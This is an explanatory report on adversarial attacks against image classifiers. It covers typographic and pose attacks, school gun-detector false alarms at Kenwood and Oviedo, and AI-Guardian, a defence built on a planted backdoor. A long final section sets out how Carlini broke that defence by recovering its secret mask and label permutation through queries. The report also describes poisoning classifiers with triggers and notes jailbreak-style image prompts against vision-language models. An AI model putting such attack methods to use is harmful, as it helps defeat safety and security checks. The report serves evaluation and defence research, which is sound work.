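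The attack works only on models that respond to written words, and an image classifier trained only on ImageNet labels is unlikely to have learned to associate the letters "iPod" with the device. The attack's success also depends on the list of descriptions that CLIP compares with the image. None of the usual descriptions fits an apple with a note on it, and people who experimented with CLIP found that better-chosen descriptions made these errors much rarer. An attacker who can edit the image file can instead perturb its pixels. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps to find a perturbation that made CLIP give the wrong label.

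Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder and inherit this weakness. In tests in 2025, written words still significantly reduced their accuracy, words added digitally had much the same effect as handwriting, and a larger language model behind the encoder reduced the problem. A related attack hides instructions in pictures. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) presents harmful requests as images of text and reports success rates of 8% for GPT-4o and 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are weak evidence of how either model would name a labelled object.

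### Unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only an object's position and orientation. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. Inception v3 labelled 83.2% of the renders correctly in ordinary views. When the positions and angles were random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

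The other 97% were not necessarily all adversarial examples, because some random positions put the object so far away that it was tiny, or so close that it did not fit in the frame. Alcorn and colleagues say that people could recognise many of the misclassified objects, but the 3.09% is a share of all the renders, including any in which a person could not recognise the object.

Their results for small rotations are more convincing, because a person would still recognise a fire truck that had turned by ten degrees. Starting from poses that the classifier labelled correctly, they found errors after turning an object by as little as 10.31° about its vertical axis, tilting it by 8.02° or rolling it by 9.17°.

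Of the poses that fooled Inception v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, both also ImageNet classifiers, while 75.5% fooled the object detector YOLOv3. This is probably because the models' training photographs mostly show vehicles upright and from the usual side, so they all lack the same views. Adding the adversarial poses to the training data did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same class.

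Across all objects and poses, the classifier returned 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. If guns behave the same way, a gun in some pose might well be labelled as a fruit. However, none of the 30 objects was a gun, and some poses of a gun would confuse people too, because a pistol seen from straight in front is little more than a small dark shape with a hole in it.

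### Edited faces and generated pictures

Image generators let an attacker alter one feature of a picture and leave the rest unchanged. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a generator that can change a person's hair colour or expression. They attacked face-verification models, which compare the embeddings of two photographs to decide whether both show the same person.

The attack first makes an edited version of the photograph, for example with blonde hair instead of black. The generator represents each version internally as a large grid of numbers, and the attack mixes the two grids:

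f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited

Here ⊙ means that each number in the grid has its own weight in β, between 0 and 1. The attack searches for the weights that bring the resulting face's embedding closest to the target person's, with a penalty for weights that change abruptly from one place to the next.

Qiu and colleagues altered faces so that they passed as the target person on a commercial face-verification platform in 67.7% of cases, without querying it beforehand. Much of this success must come from the fine details of the mixture, because the attacker controls thousands of weights and a simpler version with a single weight for the whole edit worked less well. The result therefore doesn't show that dyeing one's hair defeats face recognition. They also altered street scenes by inserting another object beside a pedestrian, which made a model that labels every part of a scene miss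 the pedestrian. This is closer to hiding a gun than the face attack is.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Many of these models work on a compressed description of the picture. A small change to this description alters shapes and textures instead of scattered pixels, so an attacker can search for changes that produce a realistic picture the classifier gets wrong.

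Fazlija and colleagues compared three diffusion attacks with three colour attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's. The attacks targeted an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. They then had 346 people rate the successful pictures, mixed with real photographs, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | What it changes | Success | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
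|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Hue and saturation of the whole picture | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours of some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours, using those typical of each kind of region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Compressed description, with the layout kept | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Picture sampled to fool the classifier but stay close in meaning | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
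| ACA | Whole picture, redrawn by the generator | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of the pictures despite the adversarial training. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack did far worse here than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because larger photographs show an object's shape and texture more clearly.

People noticed the changes in all six cases. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat altered and real pictures as equivalent if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest difference was 1.1. AdvPP was the most convincing attack but succeeded least often.

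### How studies check what people see

The participants judged whether a picture looked edited but did not name the object in it, so their ratings cannot confirm that people and the classifier disagreed about the object. This matters little for most of the colour attacks, since a purple lizard is still plainly a lizard. It matters more for ACA. According to Fazlija and colleagues, its pictures only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form. People might also label some of the pictures that fooled the classifier differently from the originals.

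Other studies rely on weaker checks that the true label stays the same. Hosseini and Poovendran showed sample pictures and noted that the objects were recognisable. Qiu and colleagues chose 17 kinds of edit that should leave a person's identity unchanged. The true label is certain in Alcorn and colleagues' renders because rotating a 3D model cannot turn it into a different object, although a person may be unable to recognise the object in the image.

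Automatic checks are not good enough to replace human raters. Natural Color Fool scored best of the six attacks on standard measures of picture quality, but the participants gave it the lowest ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the pictures, it marked 94.7% of the Natural Color Fool pictures as altered but only 29.5% of the AdvPP ones.

The direct method would be to show each altered picture to several people, ask them to choose a label from the classifier's list, and keep only the pictures on which they clearly agree. Participants also need screening. Fazlija and colleagues tested theirs for colour blindness, since someone who cannot see a change of colour will overestimate how well it is hidden. They also excluded people who failed attention checks.

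### Three disputed guns

Suppose someone uses an image generator to turn a photograph of a revolver into one of a banana in ten small stages. The last picture shows a banana, so "banana" is the correct label for it. If the classifier switches to "banana" at the fourth stage and most people switch at the seventh, the classifier is wrong at stages four to six, and those pictures are adversarial examples. Near the seventh stage, people may split 52 to 48, and then neither answer is clearly an error. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude one earlier method of generating pictures because its results may actually belong to a different class.

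A real gun painted in bright colours to look like a toy is harder to judge, because the paint can fool people too. If the list of labels contains "gun" but not "toy gun", most people would choose "gun", and a classifier that answers "hair dryer" is wrong. If the list contains both, people may choose "toy gun". A classifier that agrees with them has made the same mistake, so the picture is not an adversarial example. The paint is then an ordinary disguise, which even a better image classifier might not detect.

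When a jacket half covers a gun, whether the classifier has made an error depends on which part of the gun is visible. If the grip and trigger show and nearly everyone says "gun", the label "power drill" is wrong. If only the end of the barrel shows, people may guess that it is a pipe or a torch, and the same guess from a classifier should not count as an error. The label "jacket" is a separate problem because it correctly describes something in the picture. Fazlija and colleagues avoided such cases by using only photographs that contain a single ImageNet object. Security footage cannot be restricted in this way, so an operator who wants to know about every gun in view needs an object detector or a classifier that can return several labels.

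## School gun detectors and errors without an attacker

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that scans ordinary security camera footage for guns, and more than 600 American schools use it. In January 2025 it did not detect the pistol used in a fatal school shooting. That October it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. Nobody had altered a picture or an object in either case, so neither error involved an adversarial example.

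### From the camera to the police

The main suppliers are Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI. Their systems differ in detail, but Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' follow roughly the same steps:

1. Cameras that the school already owns send their video to the software.
2. An object detector searches the frames for people and the objects around them, and scores anything that might be a gun.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the picture to a person employed by the company.
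4. If that person also thinks it could be a gun, the company alerts the school, the police or both.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district's own safety staff also review each alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They either validate the alert, which means calling the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

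Maryland districts typically chose to run the software on only some of a school's cameras and reported paying $100 to $300 per camera per year, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025).

Human reviewers can stop a false alarm, but they cannot catch a gun that the software misses, because they never see the image. ZeroEyes told the magazine Undark that its reviewers' screens "stay absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun.

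### Antioch: a gun the cameras did not see

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was active at the time.

The company has explained the miss in two slightly different ways. After the shooting, its chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the weapon "was not visible" and that the software had not failed to recognise it, Futurism reports. About a year later, a spokesman said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of the cameras "running visual gun detection", which leaves open whether a camera without the software recorded the gun. The company now recommends turning on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible.

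If either account is right, the shooting doesn't show how well the detector recognises guns, because the detector never received a picture of one. A student grazed by a bullet sued Omnilert in 2026. He alleges that the company knew, or should have known, about limitations that could make its system fail in an emergency, while its marketing promised "unparalleled reliability".

### Kenwood: a cancelled alert that still brought the police

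On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
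| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Officers with guns drawn handcuffed the students and found no weapon. The principal told investigators that she had not noticed the cancellation until after the police had cleared the school grounds. Maryland's Inspector General for Education thought that enlarging the picture on a phone could have made her miss the message.

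It is less clear what the detector took for a gun. Omnilert's staff had looked at the picture before forwarding it, and a spokesman said it closely resembled a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips to him. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general, quoted by The Baltimore Banner, concluded that the bag had not set off the alert and that the trigger was the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket.

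These explanations may be compatible, since a hand closed around something at hip height is part of what a held gun looks like. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) report that an ordinary object detector mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for guns when people held them. They propose adding information about posture, which in one example stops the detector from reporting a book as a gun. If the inspector general is right about Kenwood, posture can also cause a false alarm when someone holds a harmless object like a gun.

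The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its police and its school board on 17 November 2026. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false imprisonment and negligence, and want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the claims. Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, said the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment" (Kelleher, *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*). Omnilert apologised to the students and said a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses the system in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

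### Oviedo: a clarinet

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after ZeroEyes' system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes trained its detector on images of more than 100 types of firearm, and its analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone calls the school or the police. Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this human check apparently failed.

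The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. If the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, the analysts may have made the same mistake as the detector. A person at the company also passed the picture on at Kenwood, although the district's staff recognised the error within two minutes.

### What the false-alarm figures count

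The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students present this as a finding that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*.

An alert about a toy gun or a police officer's own pistol may need no police response, even though the software detected what it was built to detect. ZeroEyes includes both "fake and real guns" in the more than 1,000 it says it has identified. The share of Baltimore County's alerts in which the software mistook something harmless for a gun could therefore be lower than 99%.

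A lawyer for the students, Lon Engel, says the county gets 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If both numbers are right, each camera causes a false alarm about once every two years on average. If each camera also analysed one frame per second around the clock, which is an assumption, the system would raise one false alarm for every 68 million frames, so even a very low error rate per frame can produce several false alarms a day across the district.

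### Missed guns against false alarms

The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more guns. The number of false alarms for each real gun depends mostly on how rare guns are.

In a hypothetical example, a district's cameras record 100 million harmless objects and 10 guns in people's hands during a 180-day school year.

| Threshold | Guns flagged | Guns missed | Harmless objects flagged | False alarms per school day | Share of alerts that are guns |
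|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 10,000 (1 in 10,000) | 56 | 0.09% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 2,000 (1 in 50,000) | 11 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 200 (1 in 500,000) | 1 | 2.4% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. If r is the share of objects that are guns, d the share of guns that the detector flags and f the share of harmless objects that it flags, then

P(gun | alert) = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

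Here r is about one in ten million. Even at the highest threshold, f is 20 times as large as r, so false alarms far outnumber guns. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 finds four more guns and adds 9,800 false alarms, or 2,450 for each extra gun.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends people anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is reasonable if reviewers can easily dismiss false alarms. In the middle row of the table, a reviewer who dismissed 99% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of the guns would pass on 20 false alarms and, on average, 7.6 guns, so more than a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real. In Baltimore County, the actual share stayed below 1%, although Omnilert's staff had checked at least the Kenwood picture before the district received it. At Kenwood, a mistake after the review also made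 the false alarm much more harmful.

According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. A detector's score reflects how closely a picture matches what the detector learned from its training pictures, and guns are usually far more common in those pictures than in a school corridor. The rating therefore doesn't mean there was a 90% chance that Allen had a gun. Maligireddy and colleagues' collection of 9,500 pictures included only 50 chosen as harmless.

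Walk-through scanners have the same problem. Evolv's scanners in 27 Baltimore city high schools check 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. Either no student brought one, in which case every alert was false, or the scanners missed them.

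### Why ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack are different

Little public evidence exists on how accurate these systems are in schools. Jacobs writes that ZeroEyes has released few figures on its accuracy or false alarms, and cites analysts who say it has had few independent evaluations. The criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well scientifically, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems reduce incidents. It planned to gather formal evaluations for a final report due by 1 December 2026.

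Even a good evaluation on ordinary footage would not measure resistance to an attacker. Suppose two detectors each find 95% of the guns in a set of test videos at a threshold of 0.7. A certain printed pattern lowers a gun's score from 0.9 to 0.85 on the first detector and from 0.9 to 0.2 on the second. The test videos don't contain this pattern, so both detectors get the same result, but an attacker could use it to hide a gun from the second detector only. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier was accurate on unaltered pictures but failed on all of them under attack.

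Resistance to attack doesn't imply ordinary accuracy either. A detector whose scores barely changed under any small perturbation could still give a clarinet a gun score of 0.9, and small changes to the image would not correct the error. The CIFAR-10 network with proven robustness labelled fewer than half of unaltered pictures correctly. The errors at Kenwood and Oviedo are therefore weak evidence that someone could hide a gun from these systems with a printed pattern, and fixing those errors would not prevent such an attack.

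A lower threshold produces more false alarms but also makes a gun harder to hide, because an attacker has to push the gun's score below 0.5, for example, instead of 0.9. An attacker who hides a gun from the software also gets past the human reviewers, since the software never shows them the picture. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm with an object like the turtle still has to fool the reviewers.

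Laboratory attacks have hidden people and other objects from detectors, but they may not work on a commercial gun detector in a school. We did not search for published attacks on deployed gun detectors, so we do not know whether any exist.

Someone bringing a gun into a school needs an adversarial example less than someone uploading a picture to a website does. These systems detect only visible weapons, so the person can hide the gun in a bag or under a jacket. An adversarial pattern would help only once the gun was out, when people nearby could see it too. To cause a false alarm, a realistic toy gun would probably work better than an adversarial pattern, because it could fool the human reviewers as well as the software.

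## AI-Guardian, how the defence works and what it claimed

AI-Guardian, the defence in the press reports about guns and fruit, protects an image classifier by planting a backdoor in it, a technique normally used for attacks. Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented the idea in 2023 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

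An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a classifier respond to a trigger with a preset label. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), the first such attack, BadNets, used a small patch as the trigger. The attacker adds the patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the preset one. Ordinary training then makes the classifier associate the patch strongly with that label.

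Suppose an attacker pastes a yellow square into the corner of a few hundred training pictures of guns and phones and relabels them all "apple". The trained classifier then labels a gun "apple" when the picture has the square. It still labels an unaltered gun "gun", so a normal test doesn't reveal the tampering.

Later attacks used less obvious triggers. Some blend a faint pattern into the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly, so each picture changes in a different way. In other attacks, the preset label depends on what the picture shows, so a gun might be labelled as an apple and an apple as a phone. AI-Guardian uses this last method.

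*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that any practical trigger has to keep working after someone compresses or resizes the picture. A defender has an easier job, because their own server can add the trigger after the picture arrives and they don't have to hide it from people.

### A trigger on every picture

Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) began *AI-Guardian* by asking what happens when a picture contains both an adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger. In most cases, the classifier gave the label associated with the trigger. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor on purpose and add its trigger to every incoming picture to suppress any perturbation.

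Zhu and colleagues used what they call a bijection backdoor, which sends each label to a different label. The defender knows the pairs and can translate the result back. A backdoor like BadNets would be useless for this, because it would label every picture "apple".

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, sets out the method in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a mask M, which has a 0 or a 1 for each pixel value, and a pattern Z. Together they define the trigger function t(x) = M·x + (1−M)·Z. It keeps the picture's own value wherever M is 1 and replaces it with the pattern's value wherever M is 0.
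2. Choose a permutation P, which reorders the labels.
3. Train the classifier f so that f(x) = y for an ordinary picture x with the correct label y, and f(t(x)) = P(y) for the same picture with the trigger.
4. To label a new picture, add the trigger, run the classifier and undo the permutation. The answer is g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

Carlini's reimplementation handled the third step by minimising the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each condition:

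loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(t(x)), P(y))

In this constructed example, a grey picture of a gun has four pixels, with values 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. The mask is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the pattern's third value is 1.0. The trigger function replaces only the third value, which gives 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.9.

The classifier has three labels, and P sends "gun" to "apple", "apple" to "phone" and "phone" to "gun". With the trigger in place, the classifier labels the gun "apple". The server then maps "apple" back to "gun" and returns that label.

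Suppose an attacker perturbs the picture until f labels it "phone", then sends the altered picture x′ to the server. The result depends on how the perturbation and the trigger interact.

| What happens | f(x′) | f(t(x′)) | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | gun | apple | gun |
| The trigger suppresses the perturbation | phone | apple | gun |
| The perturbation suppresses the trigger | phone | phone | apple |
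| The perturbation works despite the trigger | phone | gun | phone |

The second row shows the result the defence is meant to achieve. In the third row, the answer is wrong, but it isn't the one the attacker wanted, because the attacker didn't know P. In the last row, the classifier responds to the trigger but misclassifies the object as a phone. It therefore returns the label that stands for "phone", which the server translates back to "phone", the answer the attacker wanted.

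The last row shows a tension in the design. A BadNets trigger can completely override the rest of the picture, because the classifier needs only the trigger to produce the preset label. AI-Guardian's trigger can't, because the classifier must still tell a gun from a phone with the trigger in place to choose between "apple" and "gun" as its output. Whatever it uses to tell them apart is open to attack.

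AI-Guardian also includes a round of adversarial training. According to Carlini, it generates the adversarial examples from an earlier version of the model, whereas the standard method uses the current weights. A network trained on old examples may learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to new ones.

### What is public and what is secret

The attacker is assumed to have the classifier f, including its gradients, but not M, Z or P. The attacker can also send pictures to the protected service and see its logits. Anyone may use f without the protection.

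Assuming that f is public is sensible, but it means that all the protection comes from the three secrets. Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the trigger, since it is stored and applied only there. The limitations they listed were the need to keep the trigger secure and the lack of a theoretical guarantee for the defence.

The AI-Guardian paper did test whether existing tools could recover the trigger from the classifier. Two backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, failed, as did existing model-inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct hidden inputs from a model. These failures are limited evidence that the trigger is safe, because Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends pictures of every kind to one label, and a bijection backdoor has no such pattern. A tool designed for AI-Guardian could look for a different signature.

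### The claimed results

Zhu and colleagues reported that AI-Guardian cut the average success rate of various attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, which they describe as 30.9% better than the best earlier defences. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.9%, and labelling a picture took 0.36% longer. They also extended the method to text and speech.

The best classifiers on RobustBench still fail under attack on about a fifth of the pictures they normally get right, and making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than the drop reported for AI-Guardian. The comparison is loose because the datasets and attacks differ, but a defence that nearly eliminated successful attacks with almost no loss of accuracy would have solved much of a problem researchers had worked on for a decade.

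The test datasets included MNIST, which contains only handwritten digits. The ℓ∞ budget for MNIST was 0.25. The attacks included AutoPGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, and another attack that replaced the centre of the picture. The headline figures are averages, with no separate result for guns.

A low success rate is also weaker evidence for the defence if the attacks were aimed at f. Computing a perturbation on f and submitting it to g is a kind of transfer attack, and targeted attacks often transfer badly even between undefended models. The permutation makes this worse for the attacker because, as the third row of the table shows, a perturbation can defeat the trigger completely and still count as a failed targeted attack. Such a test measures how much the attacker is hindered by not knowing the secrets, but it can't establish that adversarial examples for g are rare or hard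 to find once someone knows those secrets.

### Whether a trigger overrides a perturbation

*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, offers some independent evidence on the premise. Yin, Wang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor, including BadNets and WaNet, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training pictures each time. They then ran PGD on pictures with and without the trigger and counted the steps it needed to change the label.

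For all six backdoors, PGD needed more steps to change the label of a picture with a trigger than of one without, and the stronger backdoors required the most steps. So a trigger does make a label harder to change, as Zhu and colleagues claimed. But PGD could still change it, and the extra steps are a minor inconvenience for an attacker who has the model's weights.

After the attack, at least 40% of the triggered pictures went back to their true label, compared with about 11% if they had spread evenly over the nine other labels. Yin and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation stops the trigger from activating the neurons that respond to it, so the classifier relies more on the rest of the picture.

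Cancelling the trigger repairs the error in an ordinary backdoored classifier, but it would cause one in AI-Guardian. If a perturbation only cancels the trigger on the gun picture, the classifier returns "gun", and the server translates that into "phone". An attacker who will accept any wrong label therefore only needs to cancel the trigger, not disguise the gun.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to AI-Guardian. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on pictures that already contained the trigger, so the perturbation could alter the trigger itself. AI-Guardian's server adds the trigger last, overwriting any changes the attacker made to those pixels. The attacker can still change all the other pixels, but may need a larger perturbation. The six backdoors also differed from AI-Guardian's, which has a preset label for every class and extra training to make the trigger stronger. The study supports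 the claim that triggers resist perturbations, but not that they reliably defeat them.

### An earlier defence with a planted backdoor

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) used backdoors as a defence before AI-Guardian did. Its "honeypot" defence plants triggers that easily produce wrong labels, on the theory that an attack following the gradient will move towards these shortcuts. The resulting adversarial examples should then activate the network in much the same way as the triggers do.

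In the honeypot defence, the defender averages the activations for pictures with the trigger and records the result as the signature. The defence then computes the cosine similarity between each new picture's activations and the signature, and rejects the picture if the similarity is above a threshold. AI-Guardian is meant to classify the picture correctly despite the attack, while the honeypot defence is meant only to detect the attack.

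Shan and colleagues reported near-perfect detection, with an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial picture a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version in two and a half hours. He first ran gradient descent on a weighted sum of two terms, one for changing the label and one for lowering the similarity to the signature. This reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it failed for them.

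Optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals can waste the perturbation budget, for example by making a picture look much less suspicious to the detector while its label stays correct. Carlini's improved attack works on one goal at a time. It takes steps to change the label while the label is still correct, and steps to avoid detection once the label is wrong. When changing the label, it removes the part of each step that would affect the similarity, so that it doesn't undo its own progress. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, so adversarial pictures almost always looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. At a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

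Shan and colleagues had also claimed protection against an attacker who did not know the signature. Carlini estimated the signature by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations. The defence only works if those examples resemble the signature, so anyone who has the network can approximate it well.

Shan and colleagues changed the defence before publishing the final version. One change made it ignore a random selection of neurons when comparing activations. Carlini did not test this version in 2020, so he called his break partial. He and four Berkeley researchers tested it the next year in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, their targeted attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared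 with the 2% originally reported.

This history is a reason to be sceptical of a low attack success rate reported by the people who designed the defence, and of relying on a secret that an attacker might estimate from the model's behaviour. It doesn't prove anything about AI-Guardian, which uses its backdoor differently. Interest in the approach has continued, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for models that several parties train together without pooling their data, in *A distributed bijection-backdoor-based adversarial examples defense method in federated learning*.

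### Warning signs in the evaluation

Carlini says he chose to attack AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". He judged it insecure by comparing its evaluation with the checklist he and others had published in 2019.

The plainest problem with AI-Guardian's evaluation is that it reported attack success rates below 30% even with an ℓ∞ budget of 2.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1.0 is enough to turn any picture into any other. An attacker who wants the answer "apple" could replace the gun with a photograph of an apple. The classifier should then return "apple" about as often as it recognises real apples, which is nearly always if the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.9%, as claimed. The attacks must therefore have failed for some reason other than the defence, so there is little reason to trust the result reported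 for a budget of 0.25.

The evaluation also reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. Carlini concedes that this is mathematically possible, but the classifier would have to recognise objects from the edges of the picture alone. An MNIST picture is 28 pixels wide, so this would leave a frame about one pixel thick, and the digits don't reach that far.

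The attack's success rate also fell in places where a larger budget should have raised it. On MNIST, AutoPGD succeeded about 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time with a budget of 1.0. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so at 1.0 the attack missed adversarial examples it had found at 0.75. Carlini found several such dips in every plot of success against budget.

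Carlini and colleagues also accept in the checklist that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but say that it should be easy to replace and that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. AI-Guardian's trigger and permutation are hard to replace because training builds them into the weights. If they leaked, the defender would have to train a new classifier.

The evaluation also left the full set of possible triggers undefined, with only a suggestion that users try different patterns. Without a definition, nobody can calculate how hard the secret would be to guess, and it is harder to test an attack that works on average over many possible secrets, as expectation over transformation does over many camera angles. The evaluation did not include such an attack.

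Zhu and colleagues had tried to extract the secret from the classifier with existing tools, but not by querying the protected service. Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output, which an attacker can find by subtracting the expected output. AI-Guardian's mask, pattern and permutation are also the same for every query, and an attacker can compare the service's logits with those of the public classifier as often as they like. Carlini used this access to recover the mask and the pattern, and recovered the permutation from the public classifier alone.

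## How AI-Guardian was broken, and where the gun example comes from

Carlini's attack recovers AI-Guardian's three secrets: the mask M that marks where the trigger goes, the permutation P of the labels, and the trigger's pattern Z. With all three, an attacker can run a copy of the protected service on their own computer and attack it like any other classifier.

Carlini published the attack on 20 July 2023. He tested it on MNIST, so each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels and each classifier has ten labels, the digits 0 to 9. The attack needs both kinds of access that AI-Guardian's designers had allowed: the weights of the public classifier f and the logits of the protected service.

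### Finding the mask

The server overwrites the masked pixels before the classifier receives the picture, so changing one of them can't change the output. Carlini finds these pixels with 785 queries, one for an all-black picture and 784 for pictures that are black except for one white pixel. If the service returns the same ten logits for one of these as for the black picture, that white pixel lies under the trigger.

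In the earlier four-pixel example, the mask was 1, 1, 0, 1 and the pattern's third value was 1.0. The server turns both the black picture 0, 0, 0, 0 and the picture with a white third pixel into 0, 0, 1, 0, so their logits match. A white first pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and the logits change. After five queries, the attacker knows that the trigger covers only the third pixel.

The attacker needs the logits of f for this, but not its weights, because one white pixel hardly ever changes the label of a black picture but nearly always changes the logits a little if it reaches the classifier. Carlini trained 100 models with different random masks, and the method recovered every mask perfectly.

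### Finding the permutation

Training teaches f to label an ordinary picture of a gun "gun" and the same picture with the trigger "apple". Adding the trigger, which is one fixed change to a few pixels, therefore makes f label almost any picture of a gun "apple", but no such change makes f label these pictures "phone".

Carlini searches for these shortcuts. For every pair of labels, he takes a batch of pictures with the first label and uses gradients from f to build a universal perturbation that gives them the second. He allows only ten steps, which is too few to find an ordinary universal perturbation but enough to find a change that training has made easy. With the permutation from the earlier example, the loss left after ten steps might look like this (the numbers are invented):

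| Pictures of | Loss for "gun" | Loss for "apple" | Loss for "phone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | – | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Apples | 3.1 | – | 0.3 |
| Phones | 0.2 | 2.6 | – |

The lowest loss in each row gives the permutation, which maps "gun" to "apple", "apple" to "phone" and "phone" to "gun". For MNIST the grid has ten rows and ten columns. Two rows could have their lowest loss at the same label, and Carlini considered a matching algorithm to prevent that, but taking the lowest loss in each row recovered the permutation in all 100 models he trained for this test.

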